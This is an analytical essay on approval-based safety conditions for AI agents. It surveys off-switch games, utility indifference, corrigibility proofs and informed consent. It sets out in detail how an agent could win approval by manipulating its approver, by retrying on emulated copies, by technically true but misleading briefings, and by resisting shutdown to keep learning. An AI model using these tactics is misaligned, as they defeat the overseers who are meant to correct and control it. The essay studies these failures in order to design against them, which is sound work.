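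An emulation would also be easier to manipulate than the original, because the agent could restart it. Suppose a terrible plan has a 1% chance of approval each time the agent describes it in a new way. A real designer would become suspicious after a few attempts. But if the agent tries each of 500 descriptions on a fresh copy, and the results are independent, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one approval. The condition would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or count every refusal.

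The emulated designer might also agree to be changed. When a reader joked that the designer faced an unhappy eternity of stupid questions, another was sure that the designer would approve of being modified to enjoy them. Someone else asked how anyone could know that such a fundamental change would preserve the designer's values. A designer modified to enjoy the questions may also give approval more easily.

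Alexandros had assumed that the AI would start a new copy for each decision and shut it down afterwards. If the copies are conscious, the AI creates and ends a mind for every decision, even one as minor as retiming a traffic light. Yudkowsky raised the same concern in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post about idealised versions of people. He wrote that the model should be abstract, so that the AI doesn't accidentally create people while deciding what they would want. But an abstract model may lose some of the accuracy that made an emulation attractive.

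### Judging 2036 by the values of 2026

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) had already given a mathematical version of the dated verdict, which he developed further in his 2015 book. In the first stage of his design, an AI that doesn't act observes people and learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. In the second stage, another AI uses this model to choose actions. It evaluates a possible future by having each modelled person rate it between 0 and 1 and then combining the ratings, in the simplest case by averaging them.

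The obvious approach is to let the people in that future rate their own recent experience. The AI could then raise its score by altering them, with brain surgery if necessary. Hibbard prevents this with a utility function that has three arguments:

u(h_m, h_x, h′)

Each h is a history, a record of what the AI has done and observed up to some date. The AI learns its model of the world from h_m. People as they are at the end of h_x judge the future h′. The AI that acts sets h_x equal to h_m, so the judges are people as they were when it learned the model. A modelled person from that date explores a simulation of the future and then rates it.

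Suppose the AI learns its model in 2026 and considers two plans for the city's roads in 2036.

| Outcome in 2036 | Rating by people as they would be in 2036 | Rating by people as they are in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer junctions | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dangerous roads, and surgery that makes everyone love them | 1.0 | 0.02 |

With the people of 2036 as judges, the surgery scores 1.0 and the junctions 0.7. The people of 2026 also give the junctions 0.7 but give the surgery only 0.02, and the AI can't change their scores by altering anyone's brain. In the 2012 version, Hibbard also fixes the list of judges at the earlier date, so the AI can't improve its score by creating people who are easy to please.

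This function is a goal, but a veto can also use the approver's judgment from a particular date. The probability of disapproval, p(a), would then be the chance that the approver, as they are in 2026, would reject what plan a leads to in 2036.

Hibbard acknowledges that the modelled people only visualise a future and don't live in it. They also see only what the simulation shows them. In the 2015 version, the AI that acts supplies the software for displaying the future, so the designers would have to make sure it couldn't tailor the display. A visitor from 2026 who explored the world of the surgery plan would meet a city of people delighted with their operations, and some visitors might find that persuasive.

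He offers no proof that his AI would avoid all unintended behaviour, but he argues that it wouldn't cause human extinction, since every sane person would give extinction a rating close to zero. This is plausible if the models of people are accurate and the simulation shows them what would actually happen.

The main drawback of this approach is that it can freeze people's values. If someone had built such an AI in 1826, it would still judge the world by the values of people who lived then, many of whom accepted slavery and very few of whom thought women should vote. Using those values as a veto does less damage than using them as a goal, because a veto only blocks the changes that people in 1826 would have rejected, but those include some of the best changes since.

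Hibbard therefore suggests periodically relearning people's values and adding new people to the list of judges, with the existing judges deciding by consensus who counts as human. He warns that this could also be risky. Proofs that certain agents won't modify their own utility functions assume that the agent can evaluate the modification and decline it, but Hibbard's update happens even if the agent's current function scores it badly.

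An agent that foresees an update in 2027 also has a reason to interfere with it, because it currently ranks outcomes by the values of 2026 and will pursue something else after the update. Its highest-scoring plan may therefore be to stop people's values from changing, perhaps by keeping them away from anything that might change their minds.

It isn't clear which date would be right. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* deals with a similar problem within one person's life. Suppose a woman is considering moving abroad and will be glad of whichever choice she makes. If we let her preferences settle which life is better for her, as seems natural, something still has to settle which of her preferences count. The paper argues that a theory is incoherent if it lets our desires determine what is good for us and our preferences determine what is better for us.

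### Considered approval

A perfect prediction of the mayor's answer includes her mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Considered approval is an attempt to use the answer Fred would give if he knew what was in the boxes.

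Philosophers have developed this idea in ideal-adviser theories, according to which what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would want for them. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses a version by Peter Railton, in which something is good for you if your fully informed self, thinking about your situation, would want you to want it.

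Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It includes only the wishes they would share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, describes people who know everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments. Nearly all of them might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might still disagree about pizza toppings.

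CEV is a goal for an AI, not a veto, but one part of it suits an approval condition well. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious about a yes from people's idealised selves and to listen carefully for a no. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. So a rough idea of what people would think after long reflection may be good enough for a veto even if it isn't good enough for a goal.

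The designer still has to specify how long the reflection should last, what the person should learn, and in what order. Yudkowsky doesn't settle this, but he names three possible problems. "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable. "Muddle" means that it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only until they get one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

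For the boxes, the distance is tiny, because Fred would accept box B as soon as he saw inside it. But Fred is a hunter-gatherer, and he would need years of education before he could say how to program a safe AI. Different educations would produce different Freds with different answers, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. If there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to take a null action, by calling a programmer or shutting down, instead of guessing.

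### Is the ideal adviser still you?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare life as a monk with life as a rock musician, your adviser needs to know what each is like from the inside, and reading about them isn't enough. But someone who has already been a rock star will experience the monastery differently from someone who has never left it. The adviser could forget one life before starting the next and remember both at the end, but it is far from obvious that anyone could absorb all those memories and judge them fairly. Different routes to full information could also produce advisers who disagree. And an adviser who has got used to perfection might think your life so limited that you would be better off dead.

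Yudkowsky responded to these objections in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He argued that an AI could compare the lives using an abstract model of what you value, so nobody would have to live them or forget them. Someone who has led a life also isn't always the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him some for that reason. Advisers who disagree could vote in a kind of parliament. He suspected that an adviser who thought you would be better off dead was just feeling a loss much more strongly than an equal gain, as people typically do. An adviser with consistent values wouldn't have this bias.

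The heroin example is convincing, but it shows how much the designer has to decide. If the monk comes to love silence, that should probably count in favour of the monastery, but the addict's craving shouldn't count in favour of heroin, and the designer has to tell the AI how to distinguish them. Yudkowsky admitted that his reply only moved this difficulty into the construction of the adviser.

*Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong page about Sobel's argument, makes the more radical suggestion that researchers could find out why people's desires change as they learn more, perhaps because of fun, intimacy, knowledge or autonomy, and consult those causes directly. That would make the adviser unnecessary, but the designers would again have to write a list of what people value, which they had hoped to avoid by using approval.

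The philosopher Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority. Becoming fully informed could change you so much that it is unclear why the resulting person should decide what is good for you. Christiano has a similar worry that long reflection may change the person who is reflecting. If an emulation of the mayor spends a thousand simulated years studying traffic, it may become so unlike her that she could reasonably ask why it should have a say over her roads. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind theories of this kind, which is that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. More reflection may remove more mistakes, but it also makes it harder to guarantee that the resulting goals meet this requirement.

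Shemmer offers a way to limit the problem by arguing that your informed self can't want you to have a desire that would be irrational for you to have or that you couldn't acquire rationally. What your informed self could reliably convey to you therefore limits what it can reasonably want for you. For an approval condition, this suggests counting only reflection that the approver could follow from where she is now. A month with the accident records would qualify, but a thousand simulated years of reflection probably wouldn't.

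Yudkowsky recommends even more restraint when people are helping each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky thinks a genie needs different precautions. He doesn't consider it helping Fred if a genie explains that a wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway because Fred insists.

### Requiring more than one verdict

A designer can require more than one kind of approval. The condition could require the mayor to say yes when asked, and also require the agent to predict that she would have said yes before the plan began and would say yes after a month of considering the facts.

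| Plan | Mayor's answer when asked | Predicted answer of the mayor before the plan began | Predicted answer after a month with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewire the mayor, then stop every car | Yes, after the rewiring | No | No |
| Build a footbridge on ground that a survey she hasn't read shows to be unstable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build the roundabout | No | Yes, wrongly | Yes |

Requiring all three verdicts blocks all three plans. We want that for the rewiring and the footbridge, but extra checks also block more good plans. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of good plans, and the errors are independent, about 73% of good plans pass all three.

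If the condition requires the mayor's actual approval, we lose some plans, including the roundabout. The agent can show her the accident records and ask again in a month, but until she says yes, the traffic lights stay and the accidents continue. If her considered approval could override her actual refusal, the city would get a safer junction. But the agent could also overrule her on any other subject whenever its model predicted she would agree after enough thought.

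## Why would an AI under this condition try to influence the people who approve?

The earlier version of plan D altered the approver so that she would never object to anything again. An agent can get nearly the same result with much less effort. Suppose it spends 5 points' worth of time and money persuading her to accept plan A, perhaps with flattery and a one-sided briefing, and then carries out plan A. This version of plan D is worth 95 points, and it reduces the chance that she disapproves from 30% to 0.1%.

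| Plan | Utility | Chance of disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30% |
| B | 60 | 1% |
| C (null action) | 0 | 0% |
| D (win the approver over, then do A) | 95 | 0.1% |

A penalty of 1,000 and a threshold of 5% both led to plan B, which is probably what a designer would want, but neither leads to B once D is available.

### How plan D gets through

D passes the 5% threshold and scores 95 points to B's 60. A stricter threshold of 0.5% makes things worse, because it rules out B but still allows D.

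With a penalty of λ points for disapproval, B scores 60 − 0.01λ and D scores 95 − 0.001λ. D starts 35 points ahead and loses a tenth as many points to the penalty, so it beats B at every λ. As λ rises, the agent switches from A to D at about 17, and from D to doing nothing at 95,000. B scores less than doing nothing once λ passes 6,000, so any penalty large enough to stop D also rules out B.

Lexicographic priority still selects the null action if nobody could object to it. If there is a 2% chance that the approver would object to inaction, it selected the cheerful leaflet before D was an option, because the leaflet had only a 0.1% chance of disapproval. It now selects D, which has the same chance of disapproval and scores 95 points to the leaflet's 1. Even an agent that can ask before acting has a reason to prefer D, which is worth about 94.9 points on average, compared with 87.8 for asking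 honestly about A and then, if necessary, about B.

The agent has a reason to influence the approver, even if it doesn't dislike her or enjoy deceiving her, because her verdict affects its score and it can change that verdict. A harsher penalty can strengthen this incentive. With λ = 200, the agent would sacrifice up to about 42 points to reduce the chance that she disapproves of plan A to 0.1% before it preferred plan B. With λ = 5,000, it would sacrifice up to 85, because B is then worth only 10.

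Yudkowsky says in *User manipulation* that any AI whose goal involves dealing with its programmers or users has a reason to "optimize" those people along with everything else, unless its designers specifically prevent it. An AI that follows instructions, for example, will expect to do better if its users give it easier ones. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI can still misbehave if it takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

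All these results for plan D assume that the condition uses the approver's verdict at the time of acting, after the influence has worked. If it uses her verdict from before the influence, D is just a version of A that takes more effort. Requiring the agent to get separate approval to win her over would also stop D, but it wouldn't stop the agent from influencing her through its choice of wording or through a daily briefing she has already approved. It would be safer if the agent had no reason to influence her, and researchers have tried several ways to arrange that.

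### An AI that isn't sure what it wants

The traffic agent treats the approver's refusal as an obstacle because it is certain that its goal is to avoid road deaths, and it learns nothing about that goal from her verdict. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI whose goal is whatever a particular person wants, but which doesn't know exactly what that is.

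In the game, a robot has a possible action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch it off. U is the action's value to the person, which the robot can only estimate.

| Robot's choice | Person would allow the action | Person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | U | 0 |
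| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative, so a robot that waits avoids every bad outcome without losing any good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

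This gives Rob a good reason to leave Alice's judgement alone. If Rob flattered her into saying yes to any hotel, her answer would carry no information, and asking would be worth only 10. Rob would lose 8 points by manipulating her, on top of the effort, so plan D is a bad plan for an agent like this.

The argument assumes that Rob's goal is to satisfy Alice's current preferences. Suppose the goal counted her new preferences after a change, and Rob could turn her into someone who values any expensive hotel at 60. Changing her would then be worth 60, compared with 18 for asking. Neth leaves this case out of the main analysis but warns that an AI may have a reason to make people's preferences easier to satisfy, and that being able to switch the AI off won't solve this problem.

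### When people make mistakes

The person in the game also has to be good at deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They model a less extreme case, in which the person sometimes decides wrongly but mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, its gain from waiting is

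σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here σ² is the variance of the robot's belief about U, which measures how unsure it is, and μ is its best estimate of U. The term r is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. A very unsure robot with a perceptive overseer gains a lot from waiting. If the person answers at random, r is zero and the robot gains nothing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that deference depends on the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the person's. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an AI too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer.

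Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make asking worse than acting without approval. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, even to herself. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she likes the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

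An approval condition would force Rob to ask Alice anyway, but it would also give Rob a reason to make sure she said yes. With a 2% error rate, asking honestly is worth about 39.7 points and a guaranteed yes is worth 40. With a 10% error rate, the difference is 3.6 points. Rob's reason for leaving Alice's judgement alone has become a reason to win her over, and Rob would see this as being for her own good.

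Perhaps an AI should sometimes overrule people who make mistakes, as the car should with the toddler. Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning looks fine if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because the AI would always defer, so designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the AI's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

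### When the AI has learned enough

A related objection is that an AI may use people as a source of information and then stop deferring to them. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch.

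The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it guesses between the other two theories, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, which may well satisfy the AI's goal better than a guess would. With a million theories instead of three, a guess would be almost worthless, so letting the programmer switch it off looks even better.

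But the AI could also refuse to be switched off, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make whichever they prefer. By the AI's theories, this is better than guessing or shutting down, but it is a disaster if people never wanted the world filled with either. In that case, the AI was uncertain only about details, and the list of theories it started with was wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model has the same limitation. A robot that can learn about the person's preferences in some other way may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide.

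Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that staying on to observe people is also an action. An AI that isn't sure this is harmless should ask permission, since it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. He also thought the paperclip AI's starting point was absurd, because it gave zero probability to everything people actually want. If an AI's final idea of human preferences were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

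Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee when it will stop and protect itself from shutdown in the meantime. He expects that any learning rule people can currently write down will settle on something far from human values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the central question as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

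The objection has some force against an approval condition even if Russell is right about that. Suppose Rob has watched Alice for years and knows the hotel is worth between 30 and 50 to her. Her answer can't improve the decision, so Rob loses nothing by manipulating her and gains something if there is any chance she will say no by mistake. Uncertainty gives an AI a reason not to manipulate her only while it can still learn from her judgement, which may not be long for a very capable AI.

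Designers can't solve this by making the AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an overly uncertain robot defers more but is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Making a no cost nothing

Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent to the thing it would otherwise try to control. *Indifference utility functions* gives a formula for an AI whose goal should change from u to v when someone presses a button. Until then, it pursues u. If the change goes through, it scores v plus a compensation C:

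C = E(u, if someone presses but the change fails) − E(v, if someone presses and the change goes through)

E stands for expected value. The compensation exactly offsets what the AI loses by changing its goal, so the AI behaves as if it cared only about u until someone presses the button.

In the approval example, rejecting plan A corresponds to pressing the button. Going ahead is worth 100 and stopping is worth 0, so the compensation for a rejection is 100. Submitting plan A honestly is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (0 + 100) = 100, while D is worth 95. The compensation succeeds in making the agent submit plan A without trying to influence the approver. But the agent also prefers submitting A to submitting B, although B is much more likely to be approved, because it plans as if nobody will object.

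An agent with no reason to seek approval also has no reason to keep the approver well informed. Suppose an honest briefing on plan A takes effort that lowers the agent's utility by 2 points, while a misleading one takes no effort. The agent's utility is 98 if it briefs honestly and 100 if it misleads, so it misleads the approver to save the effort.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a formal counterexample. An operator is equally likely to want an AI to shut down or to carry on. The AI first decides whether to manipulate the operator, and later whether to shut down. The operator asks for shutdown exactly when she wants it, unless the AI has manipulated her, in which case she may fail to ask.

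A utility-indifferent AI chooses its first move as if no shutdown request will come. Manipulating the operator raises its score on its normal task, so it does that and then follows whatever instruction she gives. If she wanted a shutdown but the manipulation kept her from asking, the AI carries on and her utility is −4. Although the AI obeys every instruction, her expected utility over all cases is −1/4. This is below zero, which Carey and Everitt use as the neutral level, and no better than if the AI had shut down.

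In another variant, causal indifference, the AI plans for both possible instructions but ignores its own influence on which one it gets. This AI prepares properly for shutdown and won't build other agents that would keep running without it. But in the counterexample, it too manipulates the operator.

An AI that aims directly at the operator's utility, like Rob, can also fail. In another example, the operator wants one of three actions and reports her choice accurately unless the AI manipulates her. Manipulation shifts her report to a different action. An AI that knows how the shift works can reverse it, give her what she wanted, and get a small gain from the manipulation. But if it is wrong about the shift, her expected utility is −2/3. If it instead does what she asks without manipulating her, she gets a utility of 2/3 however the shift works.

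The philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests another repair, in which the AI averages its present utility function with the ones it may have later. Suppose it has made 500 paperclips, worth 1 point each, and its programmers offer it a new goal under which staples are worth 10 points each. Keeping the old goal would give it 1,000 paperclips, worth 1,000 points. Switching would give it 500 paperclips and 500 staples, worth 500 points under its present function and 5,000 under the new one. The average is 2,750, so it accepts the change. But it also has an incentive to manipulate the programmers into offering goals that award more points. Goldstein proposes giving such goals less weight, or penalising effort, but the weights would need careful tuning.

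### What an obedient AI needs from its overseer

Carey and Everitt define requirements for both the AI and the operator, because the failure in their counterexample comes from the operator's instructions, not from disobedience by the AI. The AI is obedient if it shuts down whenever the operator asks. The operator is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever it is better than letting the AI continue, given the information she has. The AI is cautious if shutting it down would do no harm on average. Caution prevents the AI from making itself indispensable and then doing as it likes.

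If all three hold, the person's expected utility is at least zero. The proof divides the situations she might face into two groups. In the first, continuing would be worse than shutdown, so she asks the AI to stop and it does. In the second, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. She therefore does at least as well as if the AI had always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would give her an expected utility of at least zero.

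For an approval condition, vigilance means that the approver refuses whenever refusing is better, given the information she has. Her expectations must also match how the AI behaves, including how it chooses what to tell her. Suppose an AI describes all its software updates as routine. Eight in ten benefit the city by 10 points and two in ten set it back 50 points, so the average is −2. A vigilant approver would refuse them all, however reassuring the description. If the AI has charmed or frightened her into approving, she isn't vigilant and the proof no longer applies.

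Vigilance doesn't guarantee that each decision is good, either. If only one update in ten were harmful, the average gain per update would be 4 points. An approver who couldn't tell the updates apart could then approve all of them, including the one that loses 50 points, and still be vigilant. She would need better information to improve on that.

Some manipulation is compatible with the guarantee. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because on balance she is better off. An AI could also manipulate someone into being vigilant.

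An AI that shuts down whenever the person would want it to, whatever she says, can still leave her worse off if what she cares about changes. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, which turns out to be what she wanted. But if she comes to care only about the chatbot doing as she says, her expected utility is −1, compared with 0 if it shut down. A chatbot that leaves her judgement alone and obeys her would still serve her well after such a change.

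Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues a task subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. Plan D would fail its vigilance requirement. Checking for vigilance requires knowing when "no" is the better answer, which depends on the person's true utility function. As they acknowledge, designers who had that function could tell the AI to maximise it. They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers who debate a plan's merits, training an AI to spell out the consequences of its plans, and tools that look inside the AI for signs of lying. Each of these could help, but Carey and Everitt's guarantee of control requires that vigilance never lapse.

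### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to get by without the person's utility function. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, including shutdown, and doesn't interfere with it. Nayebi gives the AI five separate utilities:

1. Deference is 1 if the AI waits for the person's answer, and −1 if it acts or switches itself off without waiting.
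2. Switch access is 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and negative if that has changed.
3. Truthfulness is 1 if everything the AI tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is 0 if the AI's move leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and negative otherwise.
5. Task usefulness measures how well the job goes, and always lies between −B and B.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights a₁ to a₅ in decreasing order. The gaps between the weights have to satisfy three conditions:

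a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + B × a₅

a₃ > a₄/2 + B × a₅

a₄ > 2B × a₅ / m

Here m is the size of the smallest impact that the fourth utility penalises. If B = 100 and m = 0.5, the weights 703, 403, 402, 401 and 1 work. An AI that acts without waiting loses 2 × 703 = 1,406 points on deference. It could gain at most 804 + 401 + 200 = 1,405 points on truthfulness, impact and the task combined, so it waits. Ordinary numerical weights can produce this lexicographic priority because the value of the task has a limit.

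In Theorem 1, Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy for such an AI is always to wait for approval when it can, keep the off switch working, tell no lies and minimise its impact, and to pursue its task only within those limits. This is a clear improvement on the off-switch game because, unlike Rob, this AI values deference just as much when the person makes mistakes or when it already knows what she will say, so it still waits.

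Plan D becomes harder but not impossible. The AI can't lie to the approver, because it would lose 804 points. But the truthfulness utility depends only on whether each statement is true. An AI that picks the most persuasive of 1,000 accurate descriptions still scores 1, and so does an AI that says nothing. If its task is to reduce road deaths, it still gains if the approver says yes to plan A, so it could choose not to mention the ambulances that won't start, provided that this omission doesn't register as an impact.

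Theorem 1 also doesn't guarantee that people will benefit. Nayebi proves separately that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An AI can defer perfectly to someone who makes terrible decisions, and an AI that ignores its off switch can happen to do good. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and then applies Carey and Everitt's proof. The five utilities govern only the AI's behavior. The approver's vigilance is assumed, and the AI may be able to undermine it with true statements. Caution is also assumed, and it fails when stopping is dangerous, as it can be for a car in the middle of a junction.

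Two further theorems allow for errors in how the AI learns its utilities and makes its plans. For a single decision, the chance that the AI acts without approval, lies or has too much impact is at most proportional to the size of the errors. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.1 points would allow a failure rate of up to 30%, so a designer would want much wider gaps.

For a series of decisions, the theorem assumes that the AI values each round γ times as much as the one before, where γ is its discount factor. The smallest safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum greater than 4a₄. Since that margin is less than a₄, γ must be below 1/9. The proof therefore covers only extremely short-sighted agents, which value the next round less than a ninth as much as this one. It is far from covering an AI that plans a year of briefings to change the approver's mind.

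Nayebi regards the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, such as finding reliable measures of truthfulness and impact for agents that work for hours. Those measures would help, but to protect vigilance, designers would also need to measure whether the approver understands what she is approving.

### Would a benevolent AI leave the approvers alone?

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a genuinely kind goal isn't enough to keep an AI from wanting to manipulate people. An AI that wants people to flourish can't achieve this by getting rid of them, but it may still want to manage the few who can stop it, such as its operators and regulators. They sometimes intervene for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare, like legal liability or political pressure.

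An AI that adds up everyone's welfare can have a reason to manipulate the people who approve its actions, because they are few compared with the people it serves. Suppose it serves 10 million people and ten of them hold the veto. Even if manipulation destroyed all the welfare of those ten, the total would fall by only one part in a million. The AI would accept that loss if freedom from interference raised the total by more.

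Clark's argument assumes that the AI adds up welfare across people, that manipulation harms only the people manipulated, and that the AI sees no value in oversight as a way of correcting its own mistakes. Clark acknowledges that the argument has no practical effect if the drawbacks of manipulation outweigh its benefits. It also fails if the AI treats respecting people's autonomy as a rule it may never break, or if everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the AI to account, because the harm then grows with the population.

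An AI that expects its overseers to catch its errors has a reason to keep them alert, however few overseers there are. This seems the most promising solution, and it resembles Rob's original reason for asking Alice. It has the same weakness, since an AI that becomes confident in its own competence, rightly or wrongly, loses that reason.

Clark distinguishes two reasons an AI's overseers might refuse approval less often. They may trust the AI because they have examined its record and found it good, or the AI may have captured them by limiting what they can find out. An overseer who looks only at the AI's behaviour can't tell which has happened.

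## What separates free and informed approval from deceived, manipulated or intimidated approval?

A signature on a hospital consent form looks the same whether the patient understood the operation, believed a lie about it or was afraid of disappointing the surgeon. Medical ethicists have spent about fifty years working out what makes the signature valid consent, and much of their work applies to a mayor who approves an AI's plan.

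### What a valid yes requires

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern view of consent, treated it as an autonomous authorisation, meaning that the patient understands what she is agreeing to and nobody else controls her decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must be informed, agree voluntarily and be capable of making the decision. People also consent to an act under a particular description, so a mayor who approves "a software update" hasn't approved stopping every car in the city, even if the update does that.

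These conditions don't quite match the idea of false approval, which depends on whether a better-informed and freer approver would have refused. Suppose the agent lies about the cost of a footbridge that the mayor would have approved at any price. Her consent is defective, but her approval isn't false, because the truth wouldn't have changed it. Or suppose she approves a new road surface after a thorough and honest briefing, and years later it is found to give off toxic dust. Her approval was false, because she would have refused if she had known, but this kind of consent counts as valid in medical ethics, where patients can give informed consent to a drug with undiscovered side effects.

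An approval condition can only require the agent to pass on what it knows and leave the mayor free to decide. It cannot protect the city from the dust. The tests for valid consent are therefore useful to a designer, because they concern how the agent got approval, which someone can check at the time.

Doctors also treat a yes and a no differently. If a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to correct it, they still may not operate on him by force. An approval condition could sensibly copy this rule, so that a confused no still blocks a plan even though a confused yes doesn't authorise one. The city would lose some good plans this way, but because of its own officials' mistakes rather than the agent's.

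Philosophers disagree about whether informed consent requires a patient to understand the information or only to have a fair chance to. Some argue that a doctor who has explained everything clearly has done enough, even if the patient didn't listen. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to blame the doctor. But an approval condition is meant to stop bad plans, and if a mayor only skims the briefing, having had the chance to read it properly doesn't help stop a bad plan.

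### Deceiving someone without a false sentence

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. This definition works well for people but is hard to apply to a machine whose intentions are unclear. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, therefore define deception by its results, as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), borrows its definition from research on how animals deceive each other with signals.

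The choice of definition matters when, for example, a doctor explains a prognosis in obscure Latin just to sound impressive. He doesn't intend the patient to believe anything false, so he isn't deceiving her under the definition based on intention. But he can foresee that she won't understand, and in medical ethics this counts as a kind of deceit that invalidates her consent. An AI that has picked up an impressive style from its training could easily do the same.

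*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) keeps intention in the definition of deception but defines intention by behaviour. It uses a structural causal game, a diagram of what each player knows, decides and wants. In its example, one army chooses whether to retreat or defend, and its enemy chooses whether to attack. Even without saying anything, the army deceives its enemy if it acts in order to prevent an attack, the enemy believes the army is strong, and the army doesn't believe this.

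There are many other ways to mislead people with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. A rule that every sentence must be true, such as the truthfulness utility in Nayebi's design, wouldn't prevent this. That utility checks each sentence, written in a small formal language, against the state of the world and what the AI has observed.

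Suppose the traffic agent wants approval for the update that stops every car, and it writes to the mayor:

"The update takes four minutes to install. It has a 95% chance of preventing all road deaths next year. No car has ever failed to start after installing it."

The last sentence is true because no car has installed it yet. The message therefore gets the full score for truthfulness, but the mayor concludes that cars will start as usual.

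An obvious fix is to check her beliefs instead of the agent's statements. Suppose she is initially 90% sure that cars will start after the update.

| What the agent writes about starting | Her belief that cars will start | Is every sentence true? | Does the message avoid pushing her away from the truth? | Is she free of important false beliefs afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cars will start normally" | 90% → 99% | No | No | No |
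| "No car has ever failed to start" | 90% → 97% | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing | 90% → 90% | Yes | Yes | No |
| "No car will start" | 90% → 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

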